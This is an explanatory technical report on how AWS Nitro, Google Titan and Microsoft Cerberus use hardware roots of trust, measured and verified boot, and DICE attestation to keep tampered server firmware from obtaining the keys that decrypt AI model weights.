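# Hardware roots of trust and attested boot in cloud AI servers

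## Why server firmware matters to the safety of model weights

A hardware root of trust is a small security chip, or a block of circuitry inside a larger chip, that checks a server's firmware before the server may do any work. Firmware is the low-level code that starts and controls a device's hardware before any operating system runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds these checks into its Nitro System, Google into its Titan chips and Microsoft into its Cerberus design. Caliptra, an open-source design, puts them inside the processor. Cloud companies use the results to decide which machines may join their fleets and receive cryptographic keys.

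Some of those keys unlock AI models. A model consists mainly of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. According to RAND (2024), the American research organisation, training cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while someone who has the weights can process a thousand tokens (word fragments) for less than half a cent. A thief avoids the training cost, as well as any monitoring and usage limits the developer imposes.

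### Inside an AI server

An AI server has one or two host processors, the general-purpose chips (CPUs) that run the operating system. In a cloud they usually also run a hypervisor, the software that splits one machine among several customers, or tenants. Accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do the heavy arithmetic. They have their own fast memory and connect to the host over a bus called PCIe. Network cards link the server to neighbouring servers and remote storage, and solid-state drives hold local data. A baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board, lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely even when no operating system is running.

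Nearly all of these parts run firmware. The host processor and the BMC typically read theirs from boot flash, which consists of memory chips on the board connected by a simple link called the SPI bus. Other parts store their firmware internally.

A single AI server can contain many parts that run their own firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists about 25 firmware entries for one eight-GPU server, a few of them for alternative makes of the same part. They cover the BMC, the host's boot firmware, the GPUs, the switches that connect the GPUs, the PCIe switches, the Ethernet adapters, the drives and the programmable logic on the boards. Each of the six power supplies needs its own update, and updating the BMC alone takes almost 25 minutes. An earlier list for the same machine, in NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.5*, also includes separate network cards for cluster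 traffic and for storage. In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Regenscheid (2017) estimates that a system may contain tens or even hundreds of small controllers with programmable firmware, often from different manufacturers.

### The path of the weights

The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes, and they pass through several of these parts on the way to work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lays out a reference design for the journey:

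1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts them in cloud storage. The key sits elsewhere, in a key management service, so the stored file is useless on its own. (An unencrypted copy may still exist wherever the owner trained the model.)
2. A server fetches the encrypted file and asks the key service for the key. With the request it sends a signed report of the code it is running, which includes a freshly made public key.
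3. The key service checks the report. If it is satisfied, it encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back, so that only the program holding the matching private key can read it.
4. The program decrypts the weights in host memory. Here they exist unencrypted on the server for the first time.
5. The host passes them to the accelerators. If the accelerator supports it, the host encrypts the weights again for the trip; if not, they cross the PCIe bus in the clear.
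6. The accelerator holds the weights unencrypted in its own memory for as long as it runs the model. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size.

In one variant, the accelerator obtains the key itself, and the host only forwards data it cannot read. In servers with several accelerators, data also travels over the links between them, which NVIDIA can encrypt across up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 boards.

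The design assumes a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a workload's memory from the host's system software. On a server without one, the operating system and the hypervisor can read the weights from step 4 onwards. With or without this feature, protecting the weights depends mostly on the decision at step 3, because the key service cannot take back a key once a server has used it. Firmware integrity can be one of the conditions for releasing a key. Google (2024) applies this condition to storage keys, so that a machine with unintended firmware cannot decrypt the data it stores.

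### What malicious firmware can do

Intruders usually run their programs on top of the operating system. Security software may detect these programs, and as a last resort the defender can wipe the disk and reinstall. Neither method works well against malicious code in firmware.

Firmware runs before any tool that might inspect it. A network card or GPU can carry an expansion ROM, which is code that the host processor loads and executes during boot, so a corrupted card can run its own code on that processor before the operating system starts. Some firmware also keeps running after boot, with more privilege than the operating system. The BMC is the extreme case, since its firmware is outside the host operating system's control and has full access to the system's resources, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

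Malware in server firmware can also survive a reinstall of the operating system because, as Regenscheid points out, a user can replace the whole operating system and leave the platform beneath it intact. Edge Infrastructure Review, summarising a later NIST report, cites the LoJax malware as a threat that could force a data centre to rebuild or replace machines one by one. In a cloud, the malware may pass to the server's next customer. The security firm Eclypsium demonstrated this in 2019 with an attack it named Cloudborne. A customer of a bare-metal service, which rents out whole servers with no hypervisor, could implant malicious BMC firmware that stayed in place when the provider gave the server to someone else.

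Attackers exploit flaws in server firmware. On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC baseboard management controller (BMC) software to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active exploitation. The flaw, which lets an attacker bypass authentication, was the first BMC flaw on that list. In August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen further BMC flaws in products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo, Huawei and others, and found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. Boot firmware has serious flaws too. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) relays an October report by Ars Technica on a flaw, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, in boot firmware that most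 server vendors use.

The 86,000 exposed baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are weak evidence about the machines that host leading AI models, because the large clouds guard their BMCs better than the average data centre does. Google's, for example, accept only two protocols, both authenticated and encrypted. RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of a leading model's weights, and neither is known to have involved firmware. The concern is therefore based more on what firmware can access than on past thefts.

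### Blocking bad code and reporting it

The defences use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a standard formula derives from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The holder of a private key computes a digital signature from a file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the keyholder approved exactly this file, but not that the file is free of bugs.

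The root of trust is the component that everyone must assume works correctly, because every later check depends on it. *Hardware Secure Boot*, Kelly's specification for the Open Compute Project (an industry group that shares data-centre designs), describes a typical arrangement. During provisioning, a hash of the firmware signer's public key is burned into fuses on the chip, which cannot be reset. At power-on, unchangeable code in the chip copies the public key and the first piece of firmware from flash into internal memory, so that an attacker cannot swap them between the check and the use. The code then hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature, and it runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.

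Verified boot continues this process up the chain. Each stage checks the next stage's signature and runs it only if the check passes. Many engineers, including Kelly, call this secure boot. A failed check need not stop the machine from starting, because the device can use a backup copy of its firmware.

In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next stage, called a measurement, before running it, but does not block anything. The server later produces an attestation, a signed report of its measurements, and a separate system called the verifier compares them with the expected values.

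If an intruder alters a server's boot firmware, the file's hash changes, for example from one that begins with 3f to one that begins with a9. Under verified boot, the signature no longer matches the file, so the altered code never runs. Under measured boot, the altered code runs, but the server first records the new hash in storage that the code cannot rewrite. The verifier compares the recorded hash with the approved one. Because they differ, the key service withholds the decryption key, and the server's copy of the weights stays encrypted even though the intruder controls the server.

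An intruder could instead install last year's firmware, a genuine release with a known vulnerability. Its signature is still valid, so verified boot blocks it only if the chip also checks the signed firmware's security version number, which the vendor raises when it fixes a vulnerability. With measured boot, a verifier can catch the old release more easily, by removing its hash from the list of accepted hashes. Each method can catch old firmware that the other misses, which is a good reason to run both.

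NIST's Special Publication 800-193 supplied the common vocabulary for the wider task. It is the final version of Regenscheid's draft, and NIST announced it in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018). The guidelines have three aims: to protect firmware and its critical settings from unauthorised change, chiefly by accepting only signed updates; to detect corruption when protection fails; and to recover by restoring a good copy. NIST developed them with destructive attacks in mind, such as those that leave a machine unable to start, and recovery works well against these. But restoring firmware can't bring back stolen weights, so protection and early detection matter far more to a model's owner.

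### The attackers

Google describes the people it expects to attack its data centres, and RAND catalogues 38 methods of stealing weights, most of which attackers have already used against real systems. Between them they suggest six attackers to keep in mind:

- An outside intruder works over the network, and often begins by taking over the account of a real employee or contractor.
- A malicious tenant rents a machine like any other customer. On a bare-metal server the tenant can search every peripheral for a weak one, leave code in it, and wait for the next customer.
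- An insider with logins develops, tests or administers the cloud's software. Such a person could push old, vulnerable firmware to machines and then come in through the known hole.
- An insider with physical access has a legitimate reason to open the servers. Google's examples include stealing a drive, attaching a debugging tool to the motherboard, and freezing a memory module so that it keeps its contents long enough for someone to read them elsewhere.
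- A supply-chain attacker alters firmware at the manufacturer or while the hardware is in transit, before the cloud company ever switches the machine on.
- A state can combine all of these, and has the money and patience to develop methods that nobody else knows about. RAND's list runs as far as armed break-in and military takeover.

RAND mostly considers a foreign state acting in secret. A company would have a much harder time protecting the weights from its own government. The 32 experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but they differed widely on how feasible physical and supply-chain attacks are, so any ranking of the six is partly guesswork.

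Several of these attackers could also steal the weights without tampering with firmware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who compromises the model owner's AWS administrator account and can then decrypt the stored weights after a single edit to the key service's policy. This would work even if every server involved had booted correctly.

Even when an attack does go through the server, passing a boot check gives only limited assurance. If the root of trust worked properly, matching measurements show that the components it covers started with approved code, but approved code can contain flaws for many years. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years*, reported on 1 December that Anthropic and Google had found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, a code base behind much of the world's server boot firmware. A server running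 the flawed code under a genuine signature would have passed the check. It is also unclear what a passed boot check proves about the machine some hours later, when the weights are unencrypted in its memory and a technician may be standing next to it.

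## How Nitro, Titan and Cerberus check firmware before the processor starts

An attacker who can rewrite a server's boot firmware can also remove any check in it, so the check has to happen somewhere else. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run it on separate hardware, which starts before the host processor and lets that processor run only if the firmware passes.

### The reset line and the boot flash

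*Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes how an ordinary server starts. The baseboard management controller (BMC) sets up the hardware and releases the host processor from reset. The processor loads the boot firmware from the boot flash. That firmware finishes configuring the machine and fetches a boot loader, a small program on the disk, which loads the operating system. In this basic sequence, nothing checks the boot firmware before it runs.

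A separate chip can check the firmware before the processor starts if it controls the processor's reset line and the SPI bus to the boot flash. The chip holds the processor in reset, so the processor executes nothing while the chip reads the flash and checks its contents. The chip releases the processor only if the check succeeds. If it stays between the processor and the flash afterwards, it can also block unwanted writes while the server runs.

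The chip that checks the server's firmware also runs firmware, which someone could tamper with. The chip therefore starts from a boot ROM, a small program permanently fixed in the silicon at the factory. The boot ROM checks the chip's firmware, which then checks the server's.

Many companies sell or use chips of this kind. The security consultancy NCC Group's *Leapfrogging PFR Implementations* classes Titan and Cerberus with platform firmware resilience (PFR) products from Intel, AMI and Lattice. This family of products takes its aims from the NIST guidelines. NCC Group also notes that the extra device complicates an already complex boot process.

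### AWS Nitro

Nitro is the platform under every EC2 instance AWS has launched since the beginning of 2018, according to the company's whitepaper on Nitro's security design (AWS, 15 February 2024). EC2 is AWS's server-rental service, and an instance is one rented machine, virtual or physical.

A Nitro server has a main board and one or more Nitro Cards, usually in one enclosure. The main board carries the host processors and runs the customers' work. The Nitro Cards, small computers with their own AWS-designed chips and firmware, connect to the main board over PCIe and handle networking, storage and management. The primary card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the AWS services that manage it.

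*The components of the Nitro System*, a chapter of AWS's Nitro whitepaper, identifies the Nitro Controller as the system's root of trust. The Nitro Security Chip, a device on the main board, extends the Controller's authority to that board. People often use "the Nitro chip" or "the Nitro Security Chip" as shorthand for the root of trust, an easy mistake because the whitepaper's introduction credits the Security Chip with enabling secure boot for the whole system. Because the Security Chip acts on the Controller's instructions, a flaw in the Controller's boot ROM would undermine the checks on the main board even if the Security Chip worked perfectly.

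The Controller has to establish its own integrity before it can judge anything else. On the most recent hardware that the whitepaper covers, it starts as follows:

1. The Controller's main chip runs its boot ROM.
2. The boot ROM measures and verifies the early firmware in a flash memory attached to the Controller. This begins a chain in which trust passes from one stage to the next.
3. As the start-up continues, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) comes into play. A TPM is a standard security chip that stores measurements and can lock keys away.
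4. If the process detects no changes, keys locked in the TPM unlock a further set of keys. These decrypt data that the Controller needs in order to go on booting.
5. The Controller loads the firmware for the rest of the server from an encrypted solid-state drive attached directly to it. The drive's key depends on both the TPM and the verified boot features of the Controller's chip.

If the process detects a change, the data stays encrypted and start-up cannot continue. AWS immediately takes the server out of service.

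Locking the keys adds protection beyond an ordinary signature check. Software that checks a signature has to reach the right decision and then act on it, and a bug can cause either step to fail. If the keys are locked, an attacker who gets past the check still lacks the data needed to continue. The general technique is called sealing, which means encrypting a secret so that a chip releases it only if the machine booted approved software. Encrypting the drive also prevents a thief who removes it from reading its firmware or easily substituting a different version.

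All of this depends on the boot ROM being correct. AWS cannot patch the ROM because it is part of the silicon. AWS has applied formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check code, to this early boot code.

While the Controller starts, the Security Chip uses the main board's physical reset pins, which it controls, to hold both the host processors and the BMC in reset. Once the Controller has booted, it verifies the BIOS (the traditional name for the host's boot firmware), the BMC's firmware and all the other system firmware. It then instructs the Security Chip to release the processors and the BMC. Holding the BMC matters as much as holding the processors, because in an ordinary server the BMC starts first.

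On servers that use the Nitro Hypervisor, the Controller that checked the host's firmware also supplies the hypervisor. It presents the main board with a read-only drive that holds a known-good copy, and the board boots from this drive.

The Security Chip keeps working after boot. It intercepts operations on the main board's permanent storage and on slow management connections such as the SPI bus. It also sits between the BMC and the host processor on their faster PCI link, where it can act as a firewall. Firmware updates have to go through the Controller, which validates them. The Nitro Cards can receive updates to their own firmware as signed packages while they run.

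This runtime protection is most important on bare-metal servers, which lack the hypervisor that cloud companies commonly rely on to keep tenants away from the firmware. On these servers, the Security Chip prevents the host processors from updating firmware. If it works as AWS describes, it blocks the kind of route Eclypsium used in its Cloudborne attack. On servers with a hypervisor, the chip is a second barrier if a tenant breaks out of a virtual machine.

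### Google Titan

Google designed its first Titan chips in 2014 and has since put them in servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware. *Titan hardware chip* (2025), Google Cloud's account as of January that year, describes Titan as a low-power microcontroller that protects one other processor, which may be a server's main CPU, a BMC or a machine-learning accelerator. Titan connects over the SPI bus between that processor and its boot flash, where it can read every byte of the firmware before the processor does.

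When the machine powers on, seven things happen:

1. Titan keeps the processor in reset while Titan's own internal processor runs its boot ROM.
2. Titan tests its memory, including the ROM, for signs of tampering.
3. The boot ROM verifies the signature on Titan's firmware. It also mixes the identity of that firmware into the keys that the chip derives, so that different firmware produces different keys.
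4. The boot ROM loads the verified firmware.
5. Titan's firmware verifies the signature on the contents of the boot flash. Until this succeeds, Titan blocks the processor's access to the flash.
6. Titan releases the processor from reset, and the processor boots.
7. The processor's firmware carries on configuring the machine and may launch further boot images. It can measure these images and send the measurements to Titan.

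Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, meaning that Google can identify the boot firmware and operating system on a machine starting from the first instruction the processor executed.

The first instruction matters because, from step 7 on, Titan relies on the host's firmware to measure each new piece of software instead of reading it directly. Malicious code that ran even briefly before the first measurement could send Titan the hash of an approved boot image and then load a different one. Titan prevents this by checking the flash while the processor is still in reset. If the first code to run is the code Google approved, there is good reason to trust its measurement of the next stage.

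Google can also tell which microcode patches a machine fetched. These low-level patches correct a processor's internal behaviour, and some processors fetch them before executing any firmware.

Titan checks the host's firmware at every boot and whenever someone tries to update it. Google signs each release, and Titan allows only images with a valid signature into the boot flash. This stops an intruder with full control of the operating system from installing a lasting backdoor or damaging the firmware so that the machine no longer starts. Processors check the authenticity of their own microcode, but if that check is faulty, Titan's signature check still protects against forged microcode.

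Updates to Titan's own firmware follow stricter rules. The signing key is kept in an offline hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, and a set number of people must agree before anyone can use the key. Each release has a security version number, and Google's network can check which security version a chip is running.

Google Cloud describes these version numbers only for Titan's firmware, not for the host's. If the host's firmware has none, an old, vulnerable host image would pass step 5, and Google would have to detect it later from the machine's measurements.

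### Microsoft Cerberus

Microsoft announced Project Cerberus in November 2017. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip* likened it to Google's Titan, except that Titan was proprietary. Microsoft planned to give the Cerberus specifications to the Open Compute Project and intended the design to work with any make of processor.

Outsiders can study Cerberus in more detail than Nitro or Titan. *Project Cerberus* (Weimer and Hamdy, 2021), a draft specification whose first version dates from October 2018, defines the rules down to individual bits. Weimer and Hamdy work for Microsoft, but their draft sets out the options open to anyone who builds a Cerberus device and doesn't identify which ones Azure uses.

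When Cerberus protects a host processor, it is a separate chip between the processor and its boot flash, and it filters the commands that pass between them. The draft includes a bypass mode, in which the chip stops protecting the flash, and two variants of this mode in which it always blocks some unwanted commands. Weimer and Hamdy say that nobody can fully disable protection in these variants, which implies that somebody can do so in the plain configurations.

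Cerberus can hold the processor in reset while it checks the flash, much as Titan does. It can also leave the processor running without access to the flash during the check and reset the processor afterwards, or notify the processor that a check is due and carry out the check at the next reset.

#### What the manifests contain

Cerberus takes its rules from manifests, which are signed configuration files:

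- The Platform Firmware Manifest lists the firmware versions that a processor may load.
- The Platform Configuration Data file tells Cerberus which processors and components it is responsible for, and what to do when one of them fails a check.
- The Component Firmware Manifest helps Cerberus judge other devices in the server that have roots of trust of their own. Cerberus questions these devices through a separate challenge protocol.

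At boot, Cerberus checks the firmware in flash against the Platform Firmware Manifest, which describes each permitted version. For each one, the manifest gives the version's name and where in flash that name should appear. It lists the regions of flash to hash and the hash that each image should produce. It also marks the regions where the firmware may store changing data, such as settings, and gives the value of unused bytes, typically FF. Cerberus checks that every unused region contains only this value, so an intruder cannot hide code there. If the flash does not match any permitted version, Cerberus treats the firmware as untrusted.

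Because Cerberus checks firmware against a manifest of permitted versions, an operator can withdraw a vulnerable release by issuing a new manifest without it. Each manifest has a version number, and Cerberus rejects any manifest numbered lower than the current one, which prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old one. A manifest can permit several firmware versions at once, so an operator can update a large fleet gradually.

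A policy setting determines what Cerberus does when a check fails. It prevents the device from booting under the active policy, but under the passive policy it lets the device boot and only records the failure, as in measured boot.

Cerberus keeps this record in up to five Platform Measurement Registers. Software can't write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend the register with new data, according to the formula

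new value = hash(old value followed by the data).

TPMs use the same formula. Each value depends on everything before it, so later code cannot erase or reorder earlier entries without changing the final value. In a chip that guards a host, the recommended layout puts measurements of Cerberus's own firmware in register 0, and the manifests and check results in registers 1 and 2. The host can add its own measurements to registers 3 and 4.

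#### How Cerberus restores a good image

Cerberus can give one processor two flash chips. Both have the same layout and must pass the same checks, and Cerberus controls which one is in use. If one holds a corrupted image, the other can still hold a good copy.

The regions for changing data have no fixed hash to compare, so they need separate treatment. When an update fails its check, Cerberus leaves each of these regions alone, restores it from a backup if possible, or erases it, as the manifest specifies. Cerberus can also monitor a watchdog, a timer that runs out if the firmware hangs, and start recovery when that happens. The watchdog can therefore catch firmware that passes the hash check but does not work.

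A tutorial chapter also titled *Project Cerberus* compares the chip with Intel Boot Guard, which has the host processor check its own firmware. Boot Guard verifies only the host's firmware, while Cerberus also covers the BMC's and has a detailed procedure for updates and recovery. Boot Guard better resists attacks on the connections between chips because its check runs inside the processor. An external chip such as Cerberus depends on wires that a person with physical access can reach.

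### Whether Azure still uses Cerberus

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, was using Cerberus in 2022. That year Microsoft engineers, including Azure's chief technology officer, Russinovich, wrote in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* that Cerberus enforced the integrity of BMC firmware and kept malware from persisting there. In the same post they announced Hydra as a successor for part of that job. Hydra is a BMC that Microsoft designed with the chipmaker Nuvoton, with a root of trust built into the chip itself. The engineers explained that Microsoft now wanted to restrict administrators with physical access to the hardware, and that the BMC needed a secure link to any external root of trust.

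The later design is now in Azure's data centres. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* (2025) describes a control module that contains Hydra. It also describes Azure Boost, a separate controller that takes over management tasks from the host processor and admits only systems with an approved security configuration. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025), a set of slides, labels the control module as the platform's root of trust. Neither source mentions Cerberus.

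Microsoft's undated online documentation still describes Cerberus in the present tense, as a chip whose measurements help decide which hosts may join the Azure fleet. Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware* also describes the firmware of a newer chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, as building on Project Cerberus. This chip stores and uses encryption keys inside the server, and according to Kelly's slides, Microsoft put one in every new Azure server in 2025. On 30 April 2026, Microsoft announced in *Enforcing trust and transparency* that it was opening up the chip's design.

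It is likely that older Azure servers still depend on a separate Cerberus chip, while in newer ones the control module is the platform's root of trust and Cerberus runs as software inside the HSM. Microsoft says this HSM protects keys and does not describe it as protecting the host's boot flash. Microsoft also does not say how many servers have each arrangement. The 2018 draft therefore explains well how Cerberus works, but it is a poor guide to new Azure servers.

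### One altered byte in the host's firmware

Suppose an attacker changes one byte in a host's boot firmware from 74 to 75. On Intel and AMD processors, 74 can be the instruction to jump to another part of the program if two values are equal, and 75 the instruction to jump if they are not. In the right place, this change reverses a security check, so the firmware accepts a boot loader with a bad signature and rejects one with a good signature.

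The change would be difficult to make from software on any of the three designs. The Nitro Security Chip would stop a write from the host processors. Titan would reject the altered image because its signature would no longer match. Cerberus, if it is active and not in bypass mode, would filter the write or detect the result at the next check. The attacker in this example is therefore a technician who switches the server off, clips a programming tool to the flash chip, changes the byte directly and restores the power.

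On a Nitro server, the Controller starts normally because its own firmware is in a separate flash memory and is unchanged. Meanwhile, the Security Chip holds the host processors and the BMC in reset. The Controller then checks the host's firmware and finds that it has changed, so it does not give the order to release the processors, and the altered byte never runs. AWS does not say what happens next. Its statement that a changed system immediately leaves service is about the Controller's own boot. The Controller could write a good copy back, since it stores firmware on its encrypted drive and manages what the other components load, but AWS does not say that it does this automatically.

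On a Google server, the first four steps of Titan's sequence succeed and the fifth, the signature check, fails. Titan continues to block access to the flash and keeps the processor in reset. Google does not describe any automatic repair of the host's image. Savagaonkar and Porter list "remediation" among Titan's features, but they use the word for fixing bugs in Titan's own firmware and then re-establishing trust in the chip.

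If the firmware has been altered, the Cerberus chip finds a mismatch when it hashes the flash regions listed in the manifest, and it records the result in its measurement registers. Under the active policy, it prevents the processor from booting the altered image, and the server can recover from a good copy if it has one on a second flash chip. Under the passive policy, the processor boots and runs the altered firmware.

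| | AWS Nitro | Google Titan | Microsoft Cerberus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the description | February 2024 | January 2025; an earlier version appeared in August 2017 | Draft begun in October 2018, published in November 2021 |
| Blocks at power-on | Host processors and BMC stay in reset | The guarded processor stays in reset, without access to its flash | Active policy: the processor does not boot. Passive policy: nothing |
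| Blocks while running | Firmware writes from the host processors | Firmware images without a valid signature | Unwanted flash commands; checking updates as they happen is optional |
| Records | Measurements of the Controller's own boot; AWS does not mention a record of a failed host check | Identity of Titan's firmware, measurements of the host's firmware, and later measurements that the host sends | Cerberus's own firmware, the manifests in use and the result of each check |
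| Repairs | Good firmware is on the encrypted drive, but AWS describes no automatic repair of the host's flash | Google describes no automatic repair of the host's flash | Second flash chip, backups of changing data, and a watchdog that can start recovery |

The companies themselves wrote all of these descriptions. The entries on repair are the least certain, because a company may well have an automatic process that it has not published. The entries on blocking are more certain, because AWS and Google state plainly that the processor waits for the check, and any sound hash or signature check will catch a one-byte change.

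The chip catches an altered byte only if the byte is in a part of the flash that it checks. The Cerberus draft lets the operator have an image checked on every boot or only when someone updates it. The second setting is for images that an earlier, already verified piece of firmware loads. If someone alters a byte in such an image, Cerberus doesn't check the image during boot, and only the earlier firmware can catch the change. An altered byte in unused space fails the check that the space is blank. Changes in a region for changing data go undetected, because Cerberus has no expected hash for settings that the firmware may legitimately rewrite. An attacker who can't alter the code may therefore still be able to alter a setting that the code uses, such as one that turns a protection off.

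## How a chip proves its identity and its firmware version

A chip such as Titan or Cerberus can sign its measurements and send them to a verifier elsewhere in the data centre. The verifier can't learn anything about the server from a valid signature alone, because anyone can create a key pair and use it to sign the hash of the approved firmware.

The verifier must confirm that the private key exists only inside a genuine security chip. It must also confirm what firmware the chip is running, because an intruder who replaces the firmware of a genuine chip can make it sign any hash. An Open Compute Project draft on device identity therefore has verifiers authenticate a device before they examine its measurements.

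A chip usually proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. The verifier starts from a public key it already trusts, such as the chip manufacturer's, and follows a chain of certificates to the key that signed the report. A certificate from the factory can identify the chip, but it can't show which firmware the chip is running three years later. The chip can prove its firmware version only if its keys depend on that firmware.

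### DICE step by step

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a small routine that runs at every reset and derives a secret from the chip and its firmware together. The standard comes from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM. In simplified notation, the calculation is:

CDI = KDF(UDS, H(L0))

- UDS is the unique device secret, a value that differs on every chip and that only DICE can read.
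- L0, or layer 0, is the first code to run after DICE, such as a small boot loader.
- H is a hash function, so H(L0) is the measurement of layer 0.
- KDF is a key derivation function, which mixes a secret with other data to make a new secret. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the UDS, even with H(L0) in hand.
- CDI is the compound device identifier. Despite its name it is a secret, and it depends on both the chip and the code.

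The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) lets the manufacturer choose the function that combines the UDS with the measurement. One option is HMAC, a standard way of hashing data together with a key, which here is the UDS. Another is to append the measurement to the UDS and hash the result, but with the same hash algorithm this gives only about half as many bits of security as HMAC.

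The standard does not dictate what layer 0 does with the CDI. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), a paper on repairing compromised small devices, and Microsoft's open-source DICE code both use it to make two key pairs, called the DeviceID and the alias key. A typical boot runs as follows:

1. DICE hashes layer 0 and computes the CDI.
2. DICE disables access to the UDS until the next reset, erases any traces of it from memory, and starts layer 0 with the CDI.
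3. Layer 0 derives the DeviceID key pair from the CDI. The manufacturer has already issued a certificate for the public half, during production.
4. Layer 0 hashes the main firmware, layer 1, and mixes that hash with the CDI to derive the alias key pair.
5. Layer 0 uses the DeviceID private key to sign a certificate for the alias public key. This certificate can also contain the hash of layer 1 and its security version number.
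6. Layer 0 puts the CDI and the DeviceID private key out of reach, then starts layer 1 with the alias key pair and both certificates.

A chip derives the same keys on every boot as long as its code is unchanged, so its factory certificate stays usable even if the chip never stores the DeviceID private key.

To request an attestation, the verifier sends a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. Layer 1 signs the number and the measurements with the alias key. The verifier checks the manufacturer's signature on the DeviceID certificate, the DeviceID signature on the alias certificate, and the alias signature on the report. It then compares the measurements with the approved values.

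Devices with more layers repeat the pattern, and each layer combines its own CDI with the hash of the next. A corrupt layer could sign a false certificate for the layer above it, so the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, has the verifier evaluate the earlier layers before relying on a later one.

### What one changed bit does to the keys

Suppose someone flips one bit in layer 1 of one chip and one bit in layer 0 of an otherwise identical chip. The values below are invented and shortened to four digits.

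| | Original | One bit of layer 1 changed | One bit of layer 0 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 7f3a | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| Hash of layer 0 | 20c5 | 20c5 | **e91b** |
| CDI | 4d88 | 4d88 | **06f2** |
| DeviceID public key | a3b7 | a3b7 | **5ce0** |
| Manufacturer's certificate | For a3b7 | For a3b7 | For a3b7, which no longer matches the chip |
| Hash of layer 1 | 5c1e | **b807** | 5c1e |
| Alias public key | 91d4 | **2e6a** | **c73f** |
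| Alias certificate | a3b7 vouches for 91d4 and 5c1e | **a3b7 vouches for 2e6a and b807** | **5ce0 vouches for c73f and 5c1e** |

After the change to layer 1, every signature in the chain is still valid. The verifier rejects the chip only because b807 is not on its list of approved hashes, so the check depends on that list being correct. The altered firmware could send the old alias certificate instead, but it could not sign a new report without the private key that goes with 91d4.

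A change to layer 0 breaks the certificate chain. The altered code receives 06f2 as its CDI and cannot compute 4d88, which it would need to recreate the certified DeviceID key. It can sign alias certificates with its new key, 5ce0, but the manufacturer never certified that key. A legitimate patch to layer 0 has the same effect, so the manufacturer must then certify the device again. This is a good reason to keep layer 0 small and change it rarely.

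If the CDI leaks, an attacker can derive the DeviceID private key on another computer and sign certificates for any firmware. Patching layer 0 gives the chip a new CDI, and the stolen one becomes useless once verifiers stop accepting the old identity.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE* is a more detailed recipe, and it handles a change to layer 0 differently. The manufacturer certifies a key that comes from the UDS alone, and this key signs the certificate for layer 0. If layer 0 changes, the chain stays intact and the new hash appears in it. The profile also mixes in more than code:

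CDI_Attest = KDF(32, UDS, H(code + config + authority + mode + hidden), "CDI_Attest")

The number 32 is the length of the result in bytes, the plus signs join the inputs end to end, and the label in quotation marks keeps this secret distinct from others that come from the same UDS. The inputs are:

- code: the hash of the next stage
- config: security settings, such as whether a debug port is open
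- authority: a hash of the public key, or keys, that verified boot accepts
- mode: one byte that distinguishes normal operation from debugging, recovery or an unconfigured device
- hidden: an optional value that appears in no certificate

A chip with approved code but an open debug port has different attestation keys than it would with the port closed, if its designers included the port in config.

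Sealing calls for a key that survives updates, because otherwise each update would lock the machine out of its own data. For this purpose Google derives a second secret from the stable inputs:

CDI_Seal = KDF(32, UDS, H(authority + mode + hidden), "CDI_Seal")

The flipped bit leaves CDI_Seal unchanged, so the altered firmware could read sealed data if it ran. Google says this kind of sealing works well only with verified boot, which would refuse to run the altered code.

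### How Titan chips get their identity

DICE depends on trusting the factory, since the whole chain starts with a certificate or record made there. Titan follows a similar scheme, although Google designed its own system for the original chips because the relevant standards did not yet exist. According to Google Cloud, each chip gets its identity in a secure room at the contractor that packages and tests the chips. The room has four cameras, nobody is inside while the machinery runs, and the door is meant to open only in an emergency.

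An automated handler takes each new chip and connects it to a device called a Scribe. The Scribe is itself a Titan chip, under a coat of epoxy with markings that reveal tampering. Together they carry out these steps:

1. The Scribe releases the new chip from reset and sends it the provisioning firmware.
2. The new chip verifies this firmware with a public key in its boot ROM.
3. The firmware uses the chip's own random number generator to create a secret, and burns it into the chip's fuses. The Scribe never receives the secret.
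4. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and produces a personalization manifest, a record that contains the public key. A further key, built into the chip's circuit design, authenticates the manifest.
5. The Scribe reads the manifest and signs it with a key that no other Scribe has. The signed manifest goes into a registry database at Google.

When a server joins Google's production network, Google's systems check the registry for the public key of its Titan chip. A counterfeit chip can generate a valid key pair, but its public key won't be in the registry.

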